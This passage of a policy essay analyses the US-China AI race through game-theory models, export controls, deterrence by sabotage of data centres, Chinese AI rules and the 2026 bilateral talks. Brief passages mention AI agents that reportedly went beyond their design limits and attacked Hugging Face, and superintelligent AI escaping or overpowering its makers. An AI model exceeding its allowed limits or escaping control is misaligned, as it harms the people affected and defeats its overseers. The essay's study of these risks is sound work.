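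Amodei still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei underrates the American lead, particularly because catching up would not by itself show that Chinese companies could push the frontier much further. If China has advanced mainly by following, its record so far is little evidence of how well it would lead.

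Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model for research falls under the principle on speed limits. The company could continue its research with the old model, so a 90-day wait would delay it by less than 90 days. If the new model made research 20% faster, 90 days of work would take 75 days with it, so the wait would delay research by 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the delay would be 45 days. With three new models a year, the delays would add up to about six weeks at the lower speed-up and four and a half months at the higher one.

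These figures are invented, but they illustrate a real difficulty. Waiting gives up little progress while AI contributes little to research, but much more when self-improvement is fast. That is also when Amodei most wants the wait and when a Chinese company that did not wait would gain the most.

Anthropic has begun to slow down voluntarily. It postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and moved over 100 employees to safety work (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If every American company did the same, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a 6 to 12 month lead over China. Since Anthropic acted alone and its American competitors are close behind, the effect on the national lead is probably small.

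Amodei's company has an interest in these proposals, since he wants to restrict its Chinese competitors and have the law slow its American ones. It had also just raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day he published the second essay, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported. That is a reason to check his figures against other people's, and his estimate of the lead is close to those of Epoch and of Sacks, who opposes him.

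### Export controls and how large a lead is enough

Export controls could offset the effect of domestic rules on the American lead. By the same calculation, halving China's compute would add 3.25 months to that lead, as much as halving American compute would subtract. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) finds that the controls have substantially slowed China but warns that they work better against a whole industry than against a single training run. A Chinese company can therefore still gather enough chips to train one excellent model, even if the country lacks the chips to run many experiments or serve many customers.

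The United States seems to have room to tighten its export controls on chips. 80,000 Hours reports that American chips will provide about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027, and that most of the chips Chinese companies rent are in Southeast Asia. When the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. Tom's Hardware reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has allegedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips.

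The American government has not always acted as though every month counted. In January 2026 it approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, although Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it. Sacks, who has argued against safety rules by saying "every month counts", pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales when he was in the White House. He could argue, as Nvidia's chief executive does, that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But anyone who accepts losing some of the lead for that benefit has to explain why safety could never justify a similar loss.

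Qian doubts that a longer lead would persuade the United States to slow down. On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter controls would put the country further ahead and make it more comfortable slowing down, but none of them could say how large a lead would be enough. Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible", which also doesn't specify how large it must be before regulation can begin.

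Qian gives a partly psychological explanation for why Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win, even though Chinese models have consistently tested months behind. When test results are reassuring, people point instead to China's electricity, talent, data or success in applying AI, and they often mistake the government's ambitions for achievements. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

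A defender of waiting could reasonably argue that a prudent government needs a margin because nobody knows the exact size of the lead. But officials can choose how large that margin should be. If the United States had a lead of 6.5 months and wanted to keep at least three, it could adopt any rule that reduced the lead by 3.5 months or less. Halving American compute would just stay within that limit, and a six-week delay would be well within it.

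Congress could write such a figure into law and suspend a pacing rule whenever an official assessment put the lead below it. Companies that disliked the rule would then have a reason to exaggerate Chinese progress, and they could easily dispute an assessment because estimates of the lead range from four to nine months. Still, people could check a stated threshold against evidence.

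## When racing leaves every side worse off

Bessent's forecast that "China won't pause" also relies on a theory of incentives. In that theory, both countries might prefer that both be careful, but neither can risk being careful alone. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what others choose, have worked out when this is true.

### Two small games

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to develop AI carefully or to race. The invented numbers below measure how good each result is for each country, with the American payoff first.

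| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China is careful, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by being careful. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. The same holds for China, so each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds the same structure in the views of those who favour racing. If China kept racing, an American rule that slowed developers would move the United States from 1 to 0 and China from 1 to 4.

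The result depends on the table's payoff of zero for a careful country that falls behind. Suppose that country got 2 instead, perhaps because it could copy the winner's models within months and its nuclear weapons kept it safe. It would then do better to stay careful even against a racing rival. Calling the situation a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that falling behind is worse than racing side by side.

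The table also leaves out the danger of racing. Suppose that a country racing alone runs a chance *d* of a disaster that reduces its payoff to zero. On average it now gets 4(1 − *d*), which is less than 3 once *d* is above 25%. With *d* at 40%, the table becomes:

| | China is careful | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 2.4 |
| **US races** | 2.4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If each country expects the other to be careful, neither gains by racing. But if each expects the other to race, both race, because racing then gets them 1 rather than 0. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but can each catch a hare alone.

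In a stag hunt, the right choice depends on how much each country trusts the other. If *p* is the chance that China is careful, the United States gets 3*p* on average by being careful and 4(1 − *d*)*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Care is better when *p* is above 1/(4*d*):

| Chance of disaster for a lone racer | Confidence needed in the rival's care |
|---|---|
| 25% or less | no confidence is enough |
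| 30% | 83% |
| 40% | 63% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |

If disaster can also strike when both countries race, they need less trust. At *d* = 40% the figure falls from 63% to 50%.

Each government's choice depends on how great it believes the danger is. If Washington puts it at 40% and Beijing at 10%, China expects a payoff of 3.6 from racing alone and will race. The United States, if it knows this, should race too, despite its own fears. Both sides will therefore be careful only if each believes that the danger is serious, that the other side agrees, and that the other side expects care in return. When Trump calls the danger "a hoax", he gives Chinese officials reason to expect the United States to race, and so reason to race themselves even if they are frightened.

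### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how careful developers choose to be in a race. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

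A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as disaster. The break-even test for regulation used the same quantity, since a rival's lead with a badness of 20, against 100 for catastrophe, corresponds to an enmity of 0.2.

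Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and those wins are now more dangerous, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

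*s* = μ/(*en*),

so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. Teams are safest when μ is large, because skipping precautions then gains them little compared with differences in ability.

The model has two more versions, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everybody knows everybody's. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

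| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams doesn't raise the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

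Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams may take more risks when they know how capable they and their competitors are. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader has a reason to drop precautions if it sees a competitor close behind. Taken literally, this is an argument against publishing test scores that reveal how capable models are, though companies already advertise such scores. The finding doesn't weaken the case for making companies publish their precautions.

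The result on the number of teams matters more for American policy, because the American companies are also racing one another. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises, splitting an industry into more firms likewise shifts its resources towards speed. American law can restrain the race among American companies without China's consent.

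Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a country that binds itself by law, but their equations can be applied to that case. Take two countries with μ = 1 and *e* = 1, neither of which knows its capability. Without a law, both choose a safety level of *s* = 0.5. Each wins half the time, and half of all wins end in disaster, so each country has a 25% chance of succeeding. Suppose one country then commits to complete safety by law, and the other knows it. The other country can now win while taking less risk, so its best choice of *s* rises to about 0.82. It wins two thirds of the time, and the overall chance of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The country with the law wins only a third of the time, but none of its wins end in disaster, so its chance of success rises from 25% to 33%.

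In this example, a country can gain from a strict safety law even though its rival has none and it considers the rival's success as bad as disaster. Whether it gains, and by how much, depends on μ. With μ = 1.8, where the chance of disaster without the law is 10%, the careful country's chance of success rises only from 45% to 48%. With μ = 0.3, where the chance of disaster without the law is 85%, its chance of success falls from 7.5% to about 6%, because the rival can then be almost sure of winning by skipping a few precautions. The gain also depends on the rival believing that the law will be followed and that the danger is real. Still, the example contradicts the common claim that unilateral safety rules must be self-defeating in a race.

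The model is a poor forecasting tool because its formula for the chance of disaster, 1 − *s*, is only an assumption. In the model, teams choose once and cannot react as the race unfolds, every precaution slows a team down, and a team that loses can't cause a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that disaster hurts every competitor equally.

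### Luck, laggards and shared danger

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, the country with the better performance, meaning capability minus safety, doesn't always win. Its chance is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × gap)),

where the gap is the difference in performance and *m* measures how decisive the race is. With a gap of 0.5, the stronger country wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then buys a large increase in the chance of winning.

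Luck also changes the finding about information. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, because countries that discover they are far apart compete less. They cite Albert Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one. If Americans underestimate their lead over China, as Qian suspects, better public measurements might make the race less intense. But this benefit may not hold for language models, because Emery-Xu and colleagues expect high decisiveness where a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as most new language models are.

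A country that is behind may be more dangerous than the leader. According to Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a very hostile country that is close behind will cut corners on safety for a chance to gain the advantage, and the shared danger falls if it catches up. A country that is only moderately hostile, or far behind, will not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The paper also finds that making a technology safer can make countries more willing to use it, which offsets part of the safety gain.

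*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, published in July 2026, gives this some support. People played a simplified race in which they chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Governments may act differently, since they have more time to think and far more to lose. But the finding is awkward for both Amodei and his opponents, who all want to keep China behind. If China stays close behind and becomes more hostile, export controls could make its developers less careful.

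Models also differ on whether a large enough danger stops a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, although restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Yet *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race no matter how bad the catastrophe would be, as long as the winner gains enough.

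Suppose a disaster would do an amount of harm *D* to each country and is equally likely whether one country races or both do. If China is racing anyway, the United States faces the same expected loss from disaster whether or not it races, so the size of *D* doesn't affect its decision. But if a second racer makes disaster even slightly more likely, *D* does matter, and a large enough *D* is a reason to stop. A second racer probably does add danger, because its own systems might escape control and its progress puts pressure on the first. An official who says American restraint is pointless therefore has to show that it would hardly reduce the total danger, not just that China would keep racing.

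Regulation can also be a mistake in such models, as *To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) illustrates. Developers need to complete a number of steps to win. Those that follow safety procedures spend more and move more slowly, while those that skip them risk a disaster that harms only themselves.

A simple version with two developers, ignoring the cost of the safety procedures, illustrates the result. Suppose an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe one but has a chance *r* of losing everything. If both are safe, each earns half a prize in a given time. If both are unsafe, each earns 0.75(1 − *r*), which is more than half a prize when *r* is below 33%, so a safety rule would hurt them. If only one is unsafe, it earns 1.5(1 − *r*), which is more than half a prize when *r* is below 67%. Between 33% and 67%, each therefore has an incentive to be unsafe, although both would gain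 from a rule that stopped them. Above 67%, neither gains by being unsafe if the other is safe, so two developers who trust each other need no rule.

These thresholds reflect only harm to the developers. If an accident also harms the public, a rule becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk.

### The security dilemma and talk of a race

Two countries can also end up racing because they misread each other, even if neither wants to dominate. In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, whose response leaves both less secure. When Washington limits chip exports to protect itself, Beijing can see this as an attempt to keep China weak and spend more on its own chips. Washington can then take that spending as proof of China's ambitions.

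American statements make it easier to interpret an American lead as a threat. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) points out that an earlier essay by Amodei called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official who reads that essay has little reason to regard an American lead as defensive.

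Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) therefore treats talk of a race as a danger separate from any actual race. If people believe they are in a race, they may cut corners on safety, and their haste can convince others that the race is real. Arbel and Tokson call this a "hyperstition", a belief that becomes true because people act on it. In the stag hunt, such talk lowers each country's confidence that the other will be careful. If that confidence falls below the threshold, racing becomes the sensible choice even though nothing else has changed. Contributors to a Cambridge University essay series similarly warned in 2026 that the idea of an AI arms race could become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

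Companies have done much to spread the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the industry promoting it in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. It also quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". Abiri quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the American government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

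In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended funding a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. That December, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the idea had not yet significantly influenced American military and industrial policy. Mateusz cites a journalist who objected that the commission had given no evidence that the Chinese government sought AGI to gain a decisive advantage. In early 2025 Mateusz found the Chinese Communist Party more interested in particular uses of AI than in AGI, and warned that an American project meant as a response to a race might instead start one.

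However, it is hard to show that talk has caused any of the competition. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged in 2018 that the rhetoric reflected real changes, including China's announced goal of global leadership in AI. China also had economic reasons to invest in AI, whatever Americans said. The argument is better as advice to politicians than as an explanation of Chinese policy, because a leader who announces that the United States will never slow down removes one of China's reasons to slow down.

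### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman make a different argument against a race to superintelligence. They argue that racing is extremely dangerous if two assumptions are true, both of which advocates of racing accept. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do and care most about their own survival.

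Their first reason is that a race could lead to war. A country that expects its rival to gain total military superiority from an AI project has a strong motive to attack the project before it is finished. The United States could avoid this danger if China did not understand what was at stake, but then China would not be racing. It could try to keep the project secret, but satellites can detect huge data centres and spies can steal models. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly resorted to direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues add that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

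A country that avoided war could still lose control of the AI it built. A decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in AI ability, which leaves little time to develop methods of control, and an AI that can defeat any army can also overpower its makers. Even an obedient superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it overwhelming power over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect.

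Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their example, two countries get 10 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both race. If one races alone, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, a country should cooperate if it is more than 11% confident that the other will, so they believe imperfect ways of checking on each other could be enough.

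An example in Katzke and Futerman's own paper poses a problem for this conclusion. They imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the government regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But humanity as a whole has more to lose from extinction than from Chinese dominance. If China would also lose control 10% of the time, American restraint leaves a 2% chance of extinction (10% of 20%), and the American project raises it to 10%. Katzke and Futerman reply that an agreement would still be better for both countries than this gamble. That is true, but only if China can be persuaded to restrain itself too.

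Critics can also reject the assumptions about what governments believe. Hegseth considers slowness more dangerous than imperfect alignment, and an official who thinks loss of control is very unlikely would not see the race as a stag hunt. The danger to democracy may not deter the Chinese Communist Party, which does not share power now. Perry World House's 2025 collection describes traditional arms control as poorly suited to AGI, so trust may be harder to build than Katzke and Futerman expect.

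Their argument also doesn't apply to someone who wants to stay six months ahead in ordinary AI and doesn't expect anyone to gain a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman say that the United States can pursue a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. But anyone who says that "whoever wins AI wins" is assuming that the winner will gain a decisive advantage, and the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe follow from that assumption.

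### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also fear a bid for total superiority but rely on threats more than trust to prevent it. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed, because the system would threaten its survival whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. Governments would therefore sabotage any project that came close. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

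The sabotage would escalate. A government would start by spying on the rival project, and could then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail more often. If that did not work, it could openly hack the project's power or cooling systems, and finally bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that a state could not protect itself against all this. Building data centres underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. They would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

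They consider this standoff the default but admit that it needs maintenance. They say governments should put their data centres far from cities, agree not to fortify them, and make clear which actions would provoke which response. Governments should also allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer products.

Wang is a surprising co-author of this proposal, because Transformer describes him as a longtime champion of the idea that America must win an AI race with China. Yet the paper rejects a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would not wait for it to succeed. It also rejects imposing no requirements on AI companies for fear of letting China win, calling this policy neither credible nor coherent. It does not favour a voluntary moratorium either, because armed forces want the very abilities that are meant to trigger the halt, and without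 verification each side would suspect the other of secret work.

Deterrence by sabotage has serious weaknesses. An attack could escalate into war, and Hendrycks and colleagues put "broader hostilities" at the top of their ladder of responses. Sabotage might also only delay a project, since a government can repair a data centre and try again. Nuclear deterrence rests on an unmistakable event, the arrival of missiles, but no comparable event separates an ordinary training run from a bid for superintelligence. One country might therefore attack too early and another might wait too long. If AI progress comes to depend mostly on better software, the decisive advances may happen in buildings that look no different from before.

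The historical evidence is mixed on whether governments would carry out such attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Stuxnet computer program, which secretly damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. They also note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. States have evidently been more willing to sabotage weaker countries than to sabotage great powers.

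If the threat of sabotage works, it weakens the argument that rivalry justifies avoiding regulation. The United States could slow down with less fear that China would rush to build superintelligence, because it could disrupt the attempt, and it would gain less from rushing itself. But relying on the threat could be disastrous if it fails, because governments would have prepared to attack each other's data centres without preventing the race.

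### When the models support the argument from rivalry

Racing is a country's best choice in the two opening games only if falling behind is worse than racing side by side. Either the danger from racing must also be small, or the rival must be unlikely to show restraint. Bessent and Cruz rely on the claim that China will not show restraint, while Trump and Sacks play down the danger.

Anyone who accepts these assumptions has a good argument against a large unilateral slowdown, such as halting American development while China continues. But even in a prisoner's dilemma, both countries would be better off if something bound them both to be careful than if they raced, so they have a reason to seek an enforceable agreement, if one is possible.

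The models don't support opposing every safety rule either. Being "careful" in the opening tables means giving up enough speed to be overtaken. A country that requires its companies to publish test results loses a few days at most, so it still counts as racing. For rules that cause longer delays, the model by Armstrong and colleagues is the better guide because it treats safety as a matter of degree. In that model, a country can gain from binding itself even when its rival does not, as long as skipping precautions doesn't matter far more than ability in deciding who wins.

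## Whether rivals can restrain themselves together

An enforceable agreement on AI would require the Chinese government to be able and willing to restrain its companies. Defenders of the argument from rivalry doubt that it is willing. Bessent predicts that China won't pause, and Cruz says the Chinese are setting no safety limits. Cruz's claim is easier to check because it is about whether limits exist now.

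### What China already regulates

China began regulating AI services before ChatGPT was released. Rules for recommendation algorithms, which decide what videos, articles or products a person sees, took effect in March 2022. Companies must let users switch off personalised recommendations, and they may not use what they know about a customer to charge unreasonable prices. If an algorithm could influence public opinion, the company must file a description of it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

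Rules on synthetic media followed in January 2023. Companies that offer tools for making realistic fake images, voices or video must label the results and verify their users' identities. They must also tell users to get consent from anyone whose face or voice they edit.

Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to use lawfully obtained training data and keep their models' output in line with "core socialist values". A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published tests for these assessments. A model should give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. It should also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list.

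The newest rules cover AI companions and other services that imitate a human personality. A December 2025 draft would have required these services to remind users after two hours that they were talking to a machine, and to have a person take over if a user spoke of suicide. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. As the date approached, ByteDance and Alibaba prepared to disable the human-like agents that customers could design, the South China Morning Post reported.

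China still has no comprehensive AI law. In May 2026 the government confirmed that it was speeding up work on one that would build on the existing rules, according to The Free Press Journal.

Claims that China doesn't regulate AI are therefore false. China even requires a form of approval before release, the kind of rule Sacks opposes, and its companies have stayed within several months of the frontier. This is only weak evidence that requiring approval is harmless, because the Chinese checks are now quick and Chinese developers save time by following American developers.

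Cruz is closer to the truth if he means limits on catastrophic risk. Most of the Chinese rules protect the government from criticism, or consumers from fraud, addiction and unfair prices. A chatbot can refuse every question about the Tiananmen Square massacre and still help someone break into a power company's computers. The 2024 standards document tells companies to watch for AI that deceives people or copies itself, and for misuse in making biological weapons, but it sets no standard that their systems must meet on these dangers. A national AI safety framework from the same year, revised in 2025, discusses loss of control, meaning AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot correct, but the framework is only guidance.

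The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company doesn't offer to the Chinese public, so a developer can train a dangerous model and use it for its own research without an assessment. Unlike California's law, none of these rules requires developers to publish a plan for catastrophic risks.

However, the Chinese government could probably impose such limits faster than Congress could. It already has a register of algorithms, a regulator that can block a release, and companies used to obeying it. It has also been willing to sacrifice an industry. In July 2021 it banned for-profit tutoring of schoolchildren in core subjects, and a sector worth roughly $100 billion collapsed. Whether China would restrain frontier AI therefore depends mainly on what its leaders want.

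### What Chinese officials and advisers say about slowing down

"Development is paramount," Gao Wen said at a forum on AI governance in Hong Kong in December 2026. Gao directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. Responding to recent essays by Amodei and Altman, he argued that regulators shouldn't curb progress over any single worry.

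Gao did allow an exception for systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which he said restrictions should target, according to The Free Press Journal. This exception could be large, because OpenAI's agents had arguably gone beyond their design limits when they attacked Hugging Face, and Amodei's proposed speed limit applies to recursive self-improvement. Gao and Amodei disagree about a general slowdown, but they might be able to agree on a rule about self-improving systems.

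Another speaker, Gong Ke, runs a government-linked institute that studies AI development strategy. He said evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. But he also wanted to make incident reporting mandatory, and he cited civil aviation as an industry that combines strict safety rules with innovation. His example supports more regulation than he asked for, since an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it.

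Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. This uncertainty gives Chinese and American developers equal reason to leave a margin of safety.

The Chinese press has been more hostile to American calls for a slowdown. Another *Global Times* article, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), presented Amodei's proposal and Johnson's opposition to a moratorium as two ways of containing China. Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

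Like Bessent, Ma expects the other country to take advantage of any restraint. He seems to have been at least partly wrong, because Amodei and Altman have since said that their companies slowed internal development, and Altman said this put his company at a real competitive disadvantage. But Chinese officials have only the two men's statements as evidence of the slowdown.

These reactions are weak evidence of how China would respond to a fair offer. A Chinese official could reasonably reject Amodei's package because it would preserve the American lead, and still accept equal limits. Xin Qiang, an expert on the United States at Fudan University, told Chen that governance should not become a tool for locking in existing technological advantages. He was objecting to unequal rules, so his comment doesn't settle whether Beijing would accept equal ones.

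China proposed its own Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2026 it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Foreign minister Wang Yi said in October that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

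Beijing has practical reasons for this position. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reported that the new organisation offers developing countries a way to share AI, and that looser chip controls were among Xi Jinping's main requests when he visited Washington. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". The proposals are vague, and none of those reported would limit what a Chinese company may train.

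In public, though, Washington is the one refusing shared rules. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation", while Xi asked for coordination on safety. If American officials have never offered joint limits, they cannot know that China would reject them.

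### Whether China's leaders want superintelligence

A Chinese government determined to build superintelligence first would be much harder to restrain than one that mainly wanted AI in its factories and hospitals. Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced in September 2025 that his company was aiming for it.

The government's own plans put more weight on using AI widely. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 aimed for usage of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. But in April 2023 the Communist Party's Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing AGI while guarding against its risks. The statement is ambiguous, because the Chinese phrase for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI".

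*A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, judged that officials in Beijing knew of the American belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain a decisive advantage, but had probably not thought through its implications. The essay opposes export controls and tends to describe China's intentions favourably. For example, it says the companies building China's best models have little or no connection to the military, which is hard to reconcile with the army's reported purchases of DeepSeek's models.

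This evidence suggests that China's leaders had not organised a race to superintelligence by 2025, but it doesn't show that they would forgo one. They have since had more than a year to watch AI automate research and to hear American officials say that nothing else would matter if the other side won.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes Beijing as treating them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship,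 much as it had treated climate talks, while Washington treated them as a way to manage particular risks.

Biden and Xi reached one understanding in November 2024, that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But the official AI talks lapsed for more than two years. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called that gap "remarkable" given the speed of AI development. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they agreed to resume the talks.

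Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first session in New York in September, shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington. The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy has explained that such a system would be useful because governments that distrust each other could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. If a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese bank during a failed test, for instance, a quick call from Washington might prevent retaliation.

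On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI policy "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and spoke of keeping AI under human control. The two governments nevertheless agreed at the summit to create the incident channel and to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments, except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. Washington also promises another exchange "by November 2026", while Beijing promises one "in November 2026".

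Neither agreement limits what companies may build. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, noted that the American text doesn't say what counts as an incident. This is a serious omission, because a government can avoid reporting an embarrassing event by deciding it wasn't an incident. In Hong Kong, Gong similarly urged the two countries to agree on definitions and decide which incidents they must report.

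On 10 November, Bessent set out more ambitious plans for the dialogue, which he expected to include an exchange of good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. China's official account says both leaders called for cooperation, but it describes no specific safety mechanism, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) pointed out.

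After the meeting, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. He added that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the understanding in any written statement from the talks. The governments have not yet decided which operations are "major" or how much a person must do. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reported that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

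Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China. But KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

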